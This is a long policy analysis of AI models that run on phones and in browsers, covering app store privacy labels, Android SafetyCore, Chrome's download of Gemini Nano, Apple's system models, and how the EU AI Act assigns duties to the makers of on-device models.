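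Someone who reads the store page therefore can't tell the most private design from one that sends every photo to a server and then deletes it. Even when the developer has to declare that the app collects photos, the label gives a broad purpose such as "App Functionality" and doesn't have to mention a model or what the model looks for.

A developer who uses another company's software to run the model may also have to declare data that the software collects. The iPhone version of ML Kit, Google's machine-learning toolkit, collects device information, performance measurements and error codes, according to *Auf die Offenlegungspflichten für App Store-Daten von Apple vorbereiten*, the German edition of Google's guide to Apple's label. The diary's label could therefore disclose the collection of data on how fast the photo model ran, but not that the model had analysed a picture of a child.

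The privacy label also doesn't have to change when the model does. Developers can edit their answers on the label at any time without submitting a new version of the app, but if Instagram's larger model kept its results on the phone, as the older one seemed to, Instagram would have had nothing to edit.

### Apple's rule on third-party AI

Apple's guideline 5.1.2(i) also requires developers to disclose where they will share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. Apple added the reference to AI in November 2025. At the time, iGeeksBlog's *Apple's New App Review Guidelines Tighten Rules on Apps Sharing Personal Data* noted that it was unclear whether this covered small on-device models. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) lists no change to the rule in June.

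Suppose the diary's developer downloads a free photo model and runs it on the phone. The model is third-party AI in the ordinary sense, because another company made it. But that company receives no data, so the natural reading is that the developer hasn't shared any.

Apple's reviewers seem to read the rule this way too. A developer quotes a rejection notice in *App Rejected due to third Party AI Service*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. The notice tells developers to disclose what data they will send and who will receive it, and to get permission before sending it. If the app doesn't send user data to a third-party AI service, the developer only has to reply and confirm this. Developers whose apps run a model locally can therefore resolve the rejection easily, by giving their word.

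The rule has caused more trouble for apps that do use the cloud. In *iOS App Review*, another thread, the developer of an app called Tenkobo says Apple kept rejecting it over the data it sends to Google's Gemini, even after the developer added consent controls. The developer replied to the latest rejection with a video meant to show that the app already did what Apple asked. Apps that combine local and cloud models may be even harder to describe. In *Privacy, personalization, and App Store expectations*, a developer asked how to disclose such a mixture on the privacy label and was told to ask in a different part of the forum.

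Other parts of guideline 5.1.2 might apply to a local model. Under the guideline's first sentence, developers may not "use, transmit, or share" personal data without permission, and running a model on someone's photo is a use. But read literally, that sentence would also require an app to get permission before displaying the user's own name. A person who lets an app use the camera has also given a kind of permission, though probably not with age estimates in mind.

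Guideline 5.1.2(vi) is more promising. It bars developers from using data from face-mapping tools, including Apple's camera and photo software, for advertising or "use-based data mining". The wording doesn't depend on whether the data leaves the phone, so it could prohibit an app from running a model locally to estimate a user's age and choose which ads to show. To enforce the rule, Apple would have to know that the model existed and how the app used its results.

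The third-party rule would not cover the models in TikTok and Instagram if the companies made those models themselves. TikTok ran its model with software from its parent company, ByteDance.

### Who checks a label

Developers fill in both labels themselves. Google reviews the Data safety form along with the app, but says the process is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of the answers. Google may take action if it notices a discrepancy. Developers can also pay for an independent security review, but it might not check whether the form is accurate.

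*A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box* cites research by Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) on the difficulties developers have in completing these labels. Developers make errors partly because they have to know what data every outside library in the app, such as ML Kit, sends.

An auditor can catch some false labels by recording the data an app sends and comparing it with what the developer declared. This would work for the diary design that sends the word "child", if the auditor could read the traffic. An audit would find no fault with the all-local design, because its label would be accurate. Better enforcement would therefore make labels more reliable, but it wouldn't reveal a model like TikTok's.

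### Should a local model appear on the label?

The case for leaving local models off the label is that developers should have a reason to choose them. A photo that never leaves the phone can't leak from a company's server or end up in the company's training data. Apple calls on-device processing the cornerstone of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. If a local model carried the same warning as a cloud model, a developer might choose the cloud model, which is often easier to use.

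Too many warnings could also make people ignore the important ones. Models help phones focus the camera, blur backgrounds and sort pictures. Some photo apps contain dozens of them, and few users would read a list of them all.

These are good arguments against a warning, but they don't justify telling users nothing. A model can cause harm without sending data anywhere. If TikTok used its age estimates to decide who could open an account, it could let in young children and turn away adults who look young. These errors would affect some ethnic groups more than others. The app could also show different ads or hide posts because of a wrong guess. The user would see only the outcome and wouldn't know there was a guess to dispute.

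Stored results create a further risk. In the university's announcement, West says that Instagram built up a local store of information about photos, even ones the user decided not to post. A later version of the app could send that information to a server. The developer would have to declare the collection only then, after the app had been gathering the information for months.

For *Impressively Scary* (2025), West, Cagiltay and colleagues asked 21 users in the US what they thought of the two models. The researchers let participants try the models on their own faces and said they didn't know where the results went. Participants found it creepy that TikTok analysed them as soon as the camera opened. One said, "I just thought the camera just looked at you." They were more comfortable with Instagram's timing, because its model ran only after they chose a photo, but its hundreds of scores confused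 them.

Of the 11 participants asked about local processing, five said it would change how they felt and six said it wouldn't. Some of the sceptics didn't believe that a company that makes money from data would leave it on the phone, so a label that only promised local processing might not reassure them.

Twelve participants wanted apps to disclose as much as possible, five wanted only limited information, and three saw no need because they had assumed that apps already did this. Two weeks after the last interview, eight of the 17 who answered a survey said they had changed their behaviour. According to the later column, some parents turned off camera access and one person uninstalled TikTok. The sample was small, came from a university mailing list, and had no comparison group. But the results suggest that some people would act on this information if they had it.

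In their column, the researchers propose adding local AI to existing privacy labels. A label could list what data a model analyses, what triggers it, how often it runs, what it produces and why. For TikTok's model, the label might read: "Estimates age and sex from faces whenever the camera is open. Results stay on this phone." The second sentence would credit the developer for the more private design.

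To keep the list short, the stores could require an entry only when a model infers something about a person, such as age, health or mood. A model that focuses the camera wouldn't need an entry, but the diary's mood classifier would, because it classifies what someone writes as sad or angry.

The stores already ask for some information that doesn't involve sending data to a server. Google's form counts passing user data to another app on the same phone as sharing, even if the data never leaves the phone. Since 16 November 2026, Apple has required developers to declare dating features, including virtual companions that engage in sexual or romantic content, so that it can set the right age rating, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requiring Developers to Disclose Location Sharing and Dating Features in Apps* (2026). If the diary's chat model became a romantic companion, the developer would have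 to declare that whether the model ran on the phone or on a server. Apple also tells users about its own local processing in *App Store & Privacy*, which states that the store analyses their app use on the device to improve its recommendations.

A label still wouldn't help everyone whose photos a model analyzes. The boy on the beach didn't install the diary app, and a friend who appears in someone's Reel may never see Instagram's store page. A parent who read "estimates age" on a label also wouldn't learn that the model misclassifies many toddlers as teenagers. The researchers suggest publishing test results alongside the label, but they don't specify who would run the tests or check the developer's answers.

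## Models supplied by the operating system or browser

Apple and Google also supply AI models as part of the operating system or, in Google's case, the Chrome browser. No outside developer submits these models to a store. The company that makes the model also decides whether it is good enough, puts it on users' devices and chooses what to tell users about it.

### Android System SafetyCore

SafetyCore, a Google service for phones with Android 9 or later, lets other apps check content on the phone. Google Messages uses it to look for nudity. The app blurs any incoming picture that the model classes as a nude until the user taps to see it, and asks users whether they are sure before they send one. These warnings are off by default for adults and on for minors, according to Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes*.

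Google began putting SafetyCore on phones in late 2024, before the warnings were available. Malwarebytes' *Android happy to check your nudes before you forward them* (2025) traces the rollout to the October 2024 Android security update. Google's bulletin for that update didn't mention SafetyCore, and Google didn't explain the warnings until a blog post a few weeks later.

By February 2025, many people had noticed SafetyCore, an app they had never chosen to install, on their phones. It had no settings and no screen of its own. Google Play showed more than a billion installations and an average rating of 2.4 stars, and some reviewers worried that it was a virus. Google described the content warnings as "upcoming" in the store listing, which heise's *Android System SafetyCore* quotes.

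According to a Google spokesperson cited in the news article *Google Confirms Android SafetyCore Enables AI-Powered On-Device Content Classification*, SafetyCore checks content only when an app requests it through an optional feature. Google's help page *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* adds that the company receives neither the content nor the results. Kaspersky knew of no expert who had found a privacy problem with SafetyCore.

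Google replied by explaining what SafetyCore does with people's pictures, but most complaints were about how it was installed. Adults who never turned on the warnings still received the software. Users can uninstall it, though Kaspersky warns that a later update might reinstall it.

The model can also be fooled. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) tested the version on a Pixel 6 phone and found that changes people would hardly notice could make it flag harmless pictures or miss explicit ones. Google Messages blurred three harmless pictures that the researchers had altered. For ethical reasons, they chose not to show the app failing to blur an explicit picture.

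These tests show that a parent can't rely on SafetyCore to stop a determined sender. They involved deliberate tampering, so they don't measure how often it misjudges ordinary photos. Guyomard and colleagues also note that all Android devices share the same model, so a picture that gets past it on one phone should get past it on others. Google could replace the model, which might stop the pictures already in circulation, but an attacker could then make new ones.

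### The models that come with an iPhone

SafetyCore drew attention because, unlike most system models, it appeared in the list of installed apps. An inventory that Agyemang and colleagues published in November 2026 lists 320 model files on a test device running iOS 26.1. They sorted the files into 54 groups, mostly by the part of the system that uses them. One group holds 54 models that they couldn't match to any part.

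The largest named groups were for voices (32 models), ranking search results (27), managing power (22), analysing sound (17) and recognising text (15). Others dealt with health, finance, spam in text messages, and which people to suggest to the user.

Hu and colleagues found 1,883 models in the 334 iPhone apps that had any, or between five and six per app. At that rate, about 57 such apps would hold as many models as this one copy of iOS. The two studies came out about three years apart, and the test device was a simulated iPhone, so a real phone might have more or fewer models. The inventory also covers only Apple's Core ML formats. Still, someone who checked only the apps on a phone would probably miss most of its models.

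Apple's system models reach the phone in three ways:

- **With the operating system.** These models change only when the user updates iOS.
- **As test variants.** Apple can send different versions of a model to different people, separately from iOS updates.
- **On demand.** The phone downloads the model when it needs it.

Two iPhones with the same version of iOS can therefore have different models. The models can also differ by language. For example, the filter that sorts text messages in US English has a different design from the ones for Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese.

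The researchers also wrote ten phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The filters labelled eight or nine of them "transactional", the label meant for messages such as order updates. Ten is a small sample, and the researchers didn't test whether those messages would reach the inbox. But the result suggests that the filters mainly catch advertising, which matters to users who rely on them to stop fraud.

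### Chrome's 4 GB download

In May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff reported that Chrome was downloading Gemini Nano, Google's small language model, onto people's computers without asking. His post on That Privacy Guy, *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, describes a file of about 4 GB named "weights.bin". Chrome uses the model for features such as "Help me write" and scam detection.

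Hanff had set up a new Chrome profile in April to test websites automatically. Nobody had typed or clicked anything in it. According to the computer's log of file changes, Chrome created a folder for the model and had the model file in place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later.

A journalist checked this on two Macs for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. One Mac had the file, which came back within minutes after the journalist deleted the folder. The other didn't have it until shortly after a Chrome update.

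Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, updated November 2026), a guide for web developers, explains what starts the download. Usually, the first website to call one of Chrome's built-in AI functions starts it. In a new profile with scam detection active, a website may start the download just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's browser was visiting websites with a new profile, so either trigger could explain what he saw. In both cases, the user may never have asked for an AI feature.

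Hanff argues that this breaks Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners. The article requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. He also argues that Google breached the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, by not telling people clearly what it was doing.

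Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model supports scam detection and other features without sending data to the cloud. Chrome removes the model if the computer runs low on resources. Google also said that in February 2026 it began rolling out a setting that lets users turn off and delete the model. Engadget found this setting and noted that Hanff seemed to have missed it, but heise's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* reports that its writer couldn't yet see it.

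The off switch helps people who know about the model, but it isn't consent in advance. Google's best legal argument is probably that people who use Chrome expect it to protect them from scams. But Chrome also runs on computers too slow for the model and keeps working after the user turns the model off, so it is hard to call the file strictly necessary for browsing the web. The exception would fit better if Chrome waited to download the file until someone clicked "Help me write".

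The GDPR argument is weaker for the download, because the weights contain no data about the person who receives them. Hanff relies partly on Chrome's examination of the computer's hardware to decide whether to send the model. As of December 2026, no European regulator appears to have published a decision on the matter.

According to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026), Google has since told users that Chrome needs about 20 GB free before it downloads the models, although they take up only about 4 GB afterwards. Chrome also waits for a connection without a data limit.

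Users could still misunderstand what the model does. Hanff points out that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar sends questions to Google's servers, not to the local model. Someone who had heard about the 4 GB file could easily assume that the button uses the local model.

### How apps use the system's model

Suppose the diary's developer replaces the 2.5 GB chat model with the one that comes with the phone. On an iPhone, the app would use it through Apple's *Foundation Models framework*, a set of functions for sending text or images to a language model and getting a reply. The developer can also let the model call functions in the app, for example to search old diary entries.

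In 2026, Apple extended the framework to models that run on servers, including Claude and Gemini, so a developer can now use the same programming interface for a model on the phone and one in the cloud. A diary app's entries would stay on the phone with an on-device model but leave it with a cloud model. Apple's rule on third-party AI would require the developer to get the user's permission before sending the entries to another company.

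Some users will get the cloud version because their phones can't run Apple's model. In *Recommended App Store distribution strategy for apps that require Foundation Models*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the developer a_okano asked how to stop people with unsupported phones from installing an app that needs the model, and was told that the App Store has no such filter. Even a supported phone may lack the model if its owner has turned off Apple Intelligence, or if Apple Intelligence doesn't support the owner's language or region. Apple recommends that apps offer some basic functions to everyone, and another reply suggests using a different local or server model as a backup. A reviewer who tries the diary on a new iPhone might therefore never see the model that someone with an older phone will use.

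On Android, apps access Gemini Nano through AICore. Google at first limited outside developers to particular tasks, such as summarising text or describing an image. In October 2025, it released an early version of a tool that lets apps send their own prompts (Chang, Yan and Li, 2025, *ML Kit's Prompt API*). This makes the model much more useful for a diary app, but it also means Google can't test every way apps will use it.

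Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, describe how Google tries to keep the model safe. Google trains it to avoid harmful responses and, when adapting it for a particular app, adds safety examples that suit that app. AICore's filters are the last step. Zhang and Couque write that the filters cause no loss in quality, but they give no figures for how often the filters miss something harmful or block something harmless. A diary app could trigger the filters often, because people write in diaries about self-harm and abuse. Its developer would have to decide what to show a distressed user when the filters block a reply.

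AICore separates apps from each other and has no direct access to the internet. It downloads models through another Google app. That app's code is public, so outsiders can examine how the phone requests a model, but they can't examine how Google made the model.

Developers have to accept Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service*, which require them to follow Google's policy on prohibited uses and to use the service only for the features that Google documents. They may not try to extract the model's weights or use the service to develop a competing model. A developer can therefore judge Gemini Nano only by its responses, yet remains responsible for the app's safety.

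### When a system update replaces the model

The diary's developer can't secretly swap a system model for a warmer one, as they could with a model on their own server. But Apple or Google can change the system model on their own schedule, with little input from the developer. Chrome can switch to a new version of its model while the browser is running, and a website's code can't check which version it is using.

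Suppose the diary app tells the model to reply in two kind sentences and never give medical advice. The old model obeyed, but the new one sometimes suggests a dose of a sleeping pill. Apple approved the app with the old model and wouldn't review it again, because the developer hasn't submitted a new version. Google might notice the problem in one of its repeat tests, but the tests it has described look for sexual images.

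Android briefly keeps a copy of the old model, but this may not help, because Google describes it as protection against errors in the update. A model that runs properly but gives worse advice might not count as an error. The developer could rewrite the model's instructions, add a filter or switch off the chat, but couldn't go back to the old model.

Another problem is that users report offensive responses to the developer, who can't fix them if the system model caused them. The developer then has to persuade Google that the fault exists. Hundreds of developers may report the same fault to Google, or none may report it.

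### One shared model or thousands of separate ones

Shared models are probably easier to oversee. If 10,000 diary apps each had their own chat model, somebody would have to test 10,000 models, many of them made by people with no safety staff. If the apps all used the system's model, one team could test it thoroughly, a single update could fix a fault in every app, and a regulator would know whom to contact about problems.

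Outside research on a model supplied by the operating system also applies more widely than an audit of an ordinary app's model, which usually covers only that app. When Guyomard and colleagues examined one copy of SafetyCore's model, their findings applied to every Android phone that had the model. Agyemang and colleagues found that all 22 files in one model format on the iPad were identical to those on the iPhone.

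The drawback is that a fault in the shared model can affect every app that uses it. An instruction that made Gemini Nano encourage self-harm might work in many apps, whereas 10,000 separate models would fail in different ways. Testing the shared model also doesn't replace testing the apps. The same model could summarise a shopping list safely in one app and give dangerous advice in another, because each developer writes different instructions.

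A more basic problem is that the store owner is checking its own work. When another company's model causes harm, Apple or Google can reject the app, remove it or close the developer's account. Neither can credibly threaten itself with these penalties, and both want people to use their AI features. A store owner might find a fault in its own model and decide it's too minor to delay a launch, and nobody outside the company would know.

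Google put SafetyCore on a billion phones without their owners choosing it, which an ordinary developer can't do. Chrome also downloaded a 4 GB model without asking. If an iPhone app needs a large download to work at first launch, Apple requires it to state the size and ask first. Google may have had good reasons in both cases, since the models help protect people without sending their data away, but it didn't need independent approval beforehand.

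Outsiders can find problems, but the supplier decides whether to fix them. Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports about its system models, including one about a hand-gesture model that crashed the software loading it. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three reports because none of the problems crossed a security boundary. The researchers agreed with Apple about the crash, so Apple's decision isn't evidence of bias. But a security team checks whether an attacker could gain access to something, and a model that gives bad advice could easily pass that test.

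The store owners also compete with some of the developers they review. A developer who uses the system model avoids the size limits, the download and the uncertainty over whether weights count as code. Apple or Google could put rival models at a disadvantage just by interpreting their own rules strictly. There is no public evidence that either has done this to favour its own model, and Apple's decision to open its framework to Claude and Gemini suggests that it has not. But a developer whose model Apple rejected would have reason to wonder whether competition influenced the decision.

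### Google's public record of its own software

For Android apps it has released since 1 May 2026, Google publishes an entry in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, according to its *Evolving Verifiable Trust*. Each entry gives the app's name, its version number and a hash of the file, according to Google's technical guide. Anyone can compute the hash of the copy on their phone and look it up in the log. If Google, or someone who had stolen its signing keys, sent one person a special version, its hash wouldn't match any in the log.

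Google already kept such a log for the system software on its Pixel phones. It extended the log because many sensitive system apps update separately from that software, as davek, one of the people who announced the change, explains in *Binaries Under Doormats*. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* notes that apps Google hasn't updated since May don't appear in the log.

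The log would have eased some of the suspicion around SafetyCore, because researchers could have confirmed that everyone was getting the same official app. Users still couldn't have learned from it why the app was there. The log records app packages, and Google's guide doesn't mention model files that arrive separately. If AICore downloads a new version of Gemini Nano as a data file, the log may show no change.

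Google could add a hash for each model. Outsiders would then know when a model had changed and whether everyone had received the same one, which they can't easily find out today. They would still have to test the new model to learn whether it had started recommending sleeping pills.

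## The EU AI Act applied to a model inside an app

Apple and Google decide for themselves whether their system models are good enough. In the European Union, they and every app developer must also follow the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some duties and banned certain systems that make nude images of people without their consent.

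The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is the product people use, such as the diary's chat feature with its screen, filter and instructions, and the model is one part of it. Two companies can therefore have duties for the same chat, one for the system and the other for the model.

### Who is responsible for the app and the model

Most duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The definition covers free products and companies based outside the EU. The diary's developer is the provider of its mood and chat features, even if someone else trained the models.

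The chat model may also have a provider of its own, if it counts as a general-purpose AI model. This is the Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover the main possibilities:

- **The developer uses a public model.** The company that made the model and uploaded it is its provider. The website that hosts the file is not.
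- **The developer trained the model or paid someone to train it.** The developer is the provider of both the model and the system.
- **The model comes from a company that never offered it in the EU.** That company still becomes the provider when the diary app goes on sale in the EU, unless it has clearly ruled out use there. If it has, the diary's developer becomes the model's provider and has to document training that it may know nothing about.

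The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Unlike the store rules, these duties don't depend heavily on how a model reaches the phone. The Commission treats a general-purpose model as on the EU market once an app containing it appears in an app store, or once someone offers the model for public download. The diary's developer couldn't avoid the Act by moving the chat model from an AI pack to a private server.

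If the diary used Google's Gemini Nano instead, Google would be the model's provider and the diary's developer would still be the provider of the chat feature. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while a national authority would normally supervise the diary app. The AI Office generally supervises both the model and the system when one company makes them, as Google does with "Help me write" in Chrome. Under the Omnibus, it also supervises AI built into very large online platforms, such as TikTok and Instagram.

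### Estimating how much computing a model took to train

Testing whether a model can do "a wide range of tasks" is hard, so the Commission uses a rough rule. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's July update, gives the same threshold.

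For most language models, a provider can estimate the training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text, counting repeats. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. The Commission accepts estimates with a margin of error of up to 30%.

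A model with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens took about

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

This is about an eighth of the threshold. For a model with 4 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, the figure is

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP

This is more than three times the threshold, so the model probably counts as general-purpose. The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, so the smaller model would have qualified too. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that some of the small models it had used as examples were academic projects that didn't represent the market.

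The Commission also published estimates for eight models, without naming them. Seven are language models small enough for a phone:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ | Yes |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
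| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | Yes |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| H | 1 billion | Not given | 6.5 × 10²³ | Yes |

For Model H, the Commission multiplied the number of chip-hours by half the chips' top speed, which it assumed was their average speed.

A model's file size is therefore a poor guide to its legal status. The largest model in the table is the only one below the threshold, while the smallest is above it because its maker trained it on 11 times as much text. Model C is the same size as Qwen3 0.6B, the smaller of the two models in the word game Palabrita. If they are the same model, Qwen3 0.6B is general-purpose under the Commission's rule, even though its 614 MB file fits easily into one of Google's AI packs.

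The rule can also miss capable models. Companies often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. The Commission doesn't count the computing used to train the larger model, so a distilled model could be very capable and still fall below the threshold. But the threshold is only an indication. A model below it can still be general-purpose if it performs many tasks well, and one that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if it exceeds the threshold.

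When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

A second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, applies to models with "systemic risk", whose providers have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model with 4 billion parameters would need about 417 trillion training tokens to reach this threshold, about 30 times as many as in the example above. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk for other reasons, but these stricter duties are unlikely to apply to the models that now run on phones.

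### What the maker of a general-purpose model has to do

The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
2. Give information about the model to developers who want to build it into their products.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the training content.

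A provider outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there. But no authority has to see or approve the model before release.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and don't need a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because releasing the weights doesn't show where the training data came from. To qualify for the exemptions, a provider has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model for free.

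Many models that people call "open" may not meet these conditions. The Commission rules out research-only licences and those that require a special agreement once a product has a certain number of users. It also rules out models available only on the provider's own ad-supported website. Gemini Nano wouldn't qualify either, because developers aren't allowed to extract its weights.

Because of the exemption, the diary's developer has no right under the Act to documentation from the maker of an open-source model, though the developer can run any test on the weights. A developer who uses a closed general-purpose model should receive information about it but may be unable to inspect it.

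### When retraining a model makes a developer its provider

The diary's developer could download a public model and train it further to make it sound warmer. The Commission would normally treat the developer as the new model's provider only if this extra training used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the 4-billion-parameter model above, a third is about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer trained it on 100 million tokens of friendly conversation, this would take

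6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The threshold is about 47,000 times that amount. To cross it, the developer would need about 4.7 trillion tokens, far more than a small company would normally use. If the developer couldn't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ FLOP, and the developer would still fall far short of it.

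The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet this test. It chose the test because a large amount of extra training is likely to change a model significantly. But a small amount can also change how a model treats people, or undo much of its safety training. The diary's developer doesn't have to document such a change as a model provider, and the original maker can't do so if it doesn't know about the change.

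A developer who did cross the threshold would have to document only the modification and the data used for it, not the whole model.

The developer is still responsible for the chat feature as a system. The Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A chat model that the developer trained to make lonely users afraid to stop chatting might break this ban, but one that merely sounds friendly wouldn't.

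### Guessing a mood from text or from a selfie

The diary app could instead ask for a selfie each evening and have a model choose a mood from the person's face rather than from the text of the entry. The legal duties would then be very different, even though the calendar would look the same.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about their physical or behavioural characteristics, such as an image of a face. Mayer Brown notes that draft Commission guidance from May 2026 reads "biometric data" broadly, so the data needn't identify anyone. A selfie that a model checks for signs of sadness therefore counts as biometric data. The words in a diary entry probably don't, because they record what the person chose to write rather than measuring the body.

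| | Mood from diary text | Mood from a selfie |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition under the Act? | Probably not | Yes |
| Duty to tell people about it | None specific to emotion recognition | Yes, for the deployer, since August 2026 |
| High-risk? | Not for this reason | Yes, with duties from December 2027 |
| Check by an outside body before release | No | Possibly |

A voice diary that turned speech into text and classified only the words would be like the existing mood classifier, but one that analysed the voice for trembling would be using biometric data. Typing speed could count as a behavioural characteristic too, so the developer would have to be careful about adding it to the text classifier.

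The developer of the text classifier has few duties under the Act beyond helping staff understand AI. The selfie version is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so from December 2027 its developer will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, give clear instructions, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release. An outside body may have to assess the system first, unless the developer fully applies official standards and chooses to do the assessment itself. This would be a rare case of someone other than the developer or the store checking an on-device model before release.

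The Act has exceptions for minor tasks, but they don't cover systems that profile people. Mayer Brown reports that under the draft guidance, simply sorting people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling, but making a judgement about a person is. Deciding that someone is sad looks like a judgement, so the developer probably couldn't use the exceptions.

Lawmakers were right to worry about systems that claim to read emotions from faces, because the science behind them is doubtful. But a diary entry can reveal far more about someone's mental health than a selfie. The two versions carry different duties because they use different kinds of data, regardless of how private the result is. EU data protection law applies to both, and a diary app that claims to treat depression might also be a medical device.

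### Is anyone the "deployer"?

Some of the Act's duties fall on the deployer, not the provider. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, another law firm's summary, lists two of these duties: telling people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use, and labelling deepfakes. Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell the provider about problems.

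A woman who takes a selfie for her own diary isn't a deployer, because her use is personal, so either the developer is the deployer or there is no deployer.

If the model ran on a server, the developer would struggle to deny using the system, because its own machines would analyse every selfie. The Omnibus refers to companies that are both provider and deployer. When the model runs on the woman's phone, the developer could argue that it only supplied the software and that she uses it.

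It seems better to identify the deployer by who controls the model and benefits from it than by who owns the chip. In the diary example, the woman presses a button because she wants to record her mood, so probably nobody is the deployer. Nobody asked for the age and sex estimates that West and colleagues found in TikTok. TikTok decided when the model ran and what happened to the results, so it would be fairer to call it the deployer, even though the model ran on users' phones.

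If TikTok still used such a model in the EU, it might have to tell people about it, because sorting people by age or sex from their faces can count as biometric categorisation. The Act makes an exception for sorting that is secondary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. TikTok would have to show that its model met both conditions.

This reading wouldn't help everyone. If the woman photographed a friend and the diary guessed the friend's mood, the woman would have no duty under the Act to tell the friend, and the developer might not either. But a therapist who used the app with clients as part of treatment would be a deployer.

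The gap is narrower than it first appears because the most important duties for the chat feature fall on the provider. The provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content. Neither duty depends on whether the user is a private person.

The Commission could deal with much of the remaining problem by explaining who must give the notice when a private person uses emotion recognition. The provider is the obvious candidate, since it could put a message on the camera screen. The friend might then see the message if she was looking at the phone.

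### Logs and incident reports without a server

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers have to keep these logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. If the diary's selfie model runs locally, the logs stay on the phone, outside the developer's control, and the phone's owner isn't a deployer. The Act might therefore require the developer to build in logging without requiring anyone to keep the logs.

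To avoid sending everything to the developer, the app could keep a short log on the phone, with the model's version and any errors, and let the user attach it to a complaint.

The provider of a high-risk system must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The developer of a local model has no server logs, so the deadline may not start until somebody complains. The Commission must publish guidance by September 2027 on monitoring high-risk systems after release, and could use it to explain what a provider of a local model should do.

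The chat model presents a more serious problem. An ordinary diary chat isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and the model inside it falls far below the compute threshold for systemic risk. The Act's incident rules therefore wouldn't require the developer or the model's maker to report it if the chat encouraged someone to kill themselves. The reporting duty would apply to the selfie feature, even though that feature may only put the wrong colour on a calendar.

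People who believe someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Eduverse's reference edition of the law. But the only evidence might be on the user's locked phone.

### Marking text and images on the phone

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a way that computers can detect. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The diary's developer has this duty because it is the provider of the chat feature. The voluntary code of practice on marking generally calls for several layers of marks, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

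An app can mark its model's output without a server. When an image model finishes a picture, the app can add a note to the file's metadata and hide a faint pattern in the pixels. For text, the app can make the model favour certain words so that a detector can later recognise the pattern. This works badly for short texts, such as two-sentence replies in a diary chat, because the detector has few words to check.

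If the app's code adds the marks, someone who copies the model file into another program gets unmarked output. The developer of a server model doesn't have this problem, because users never receive the file. Training the model to leave a mark would be safer, though someone with the weights might be able to remove it with further training.

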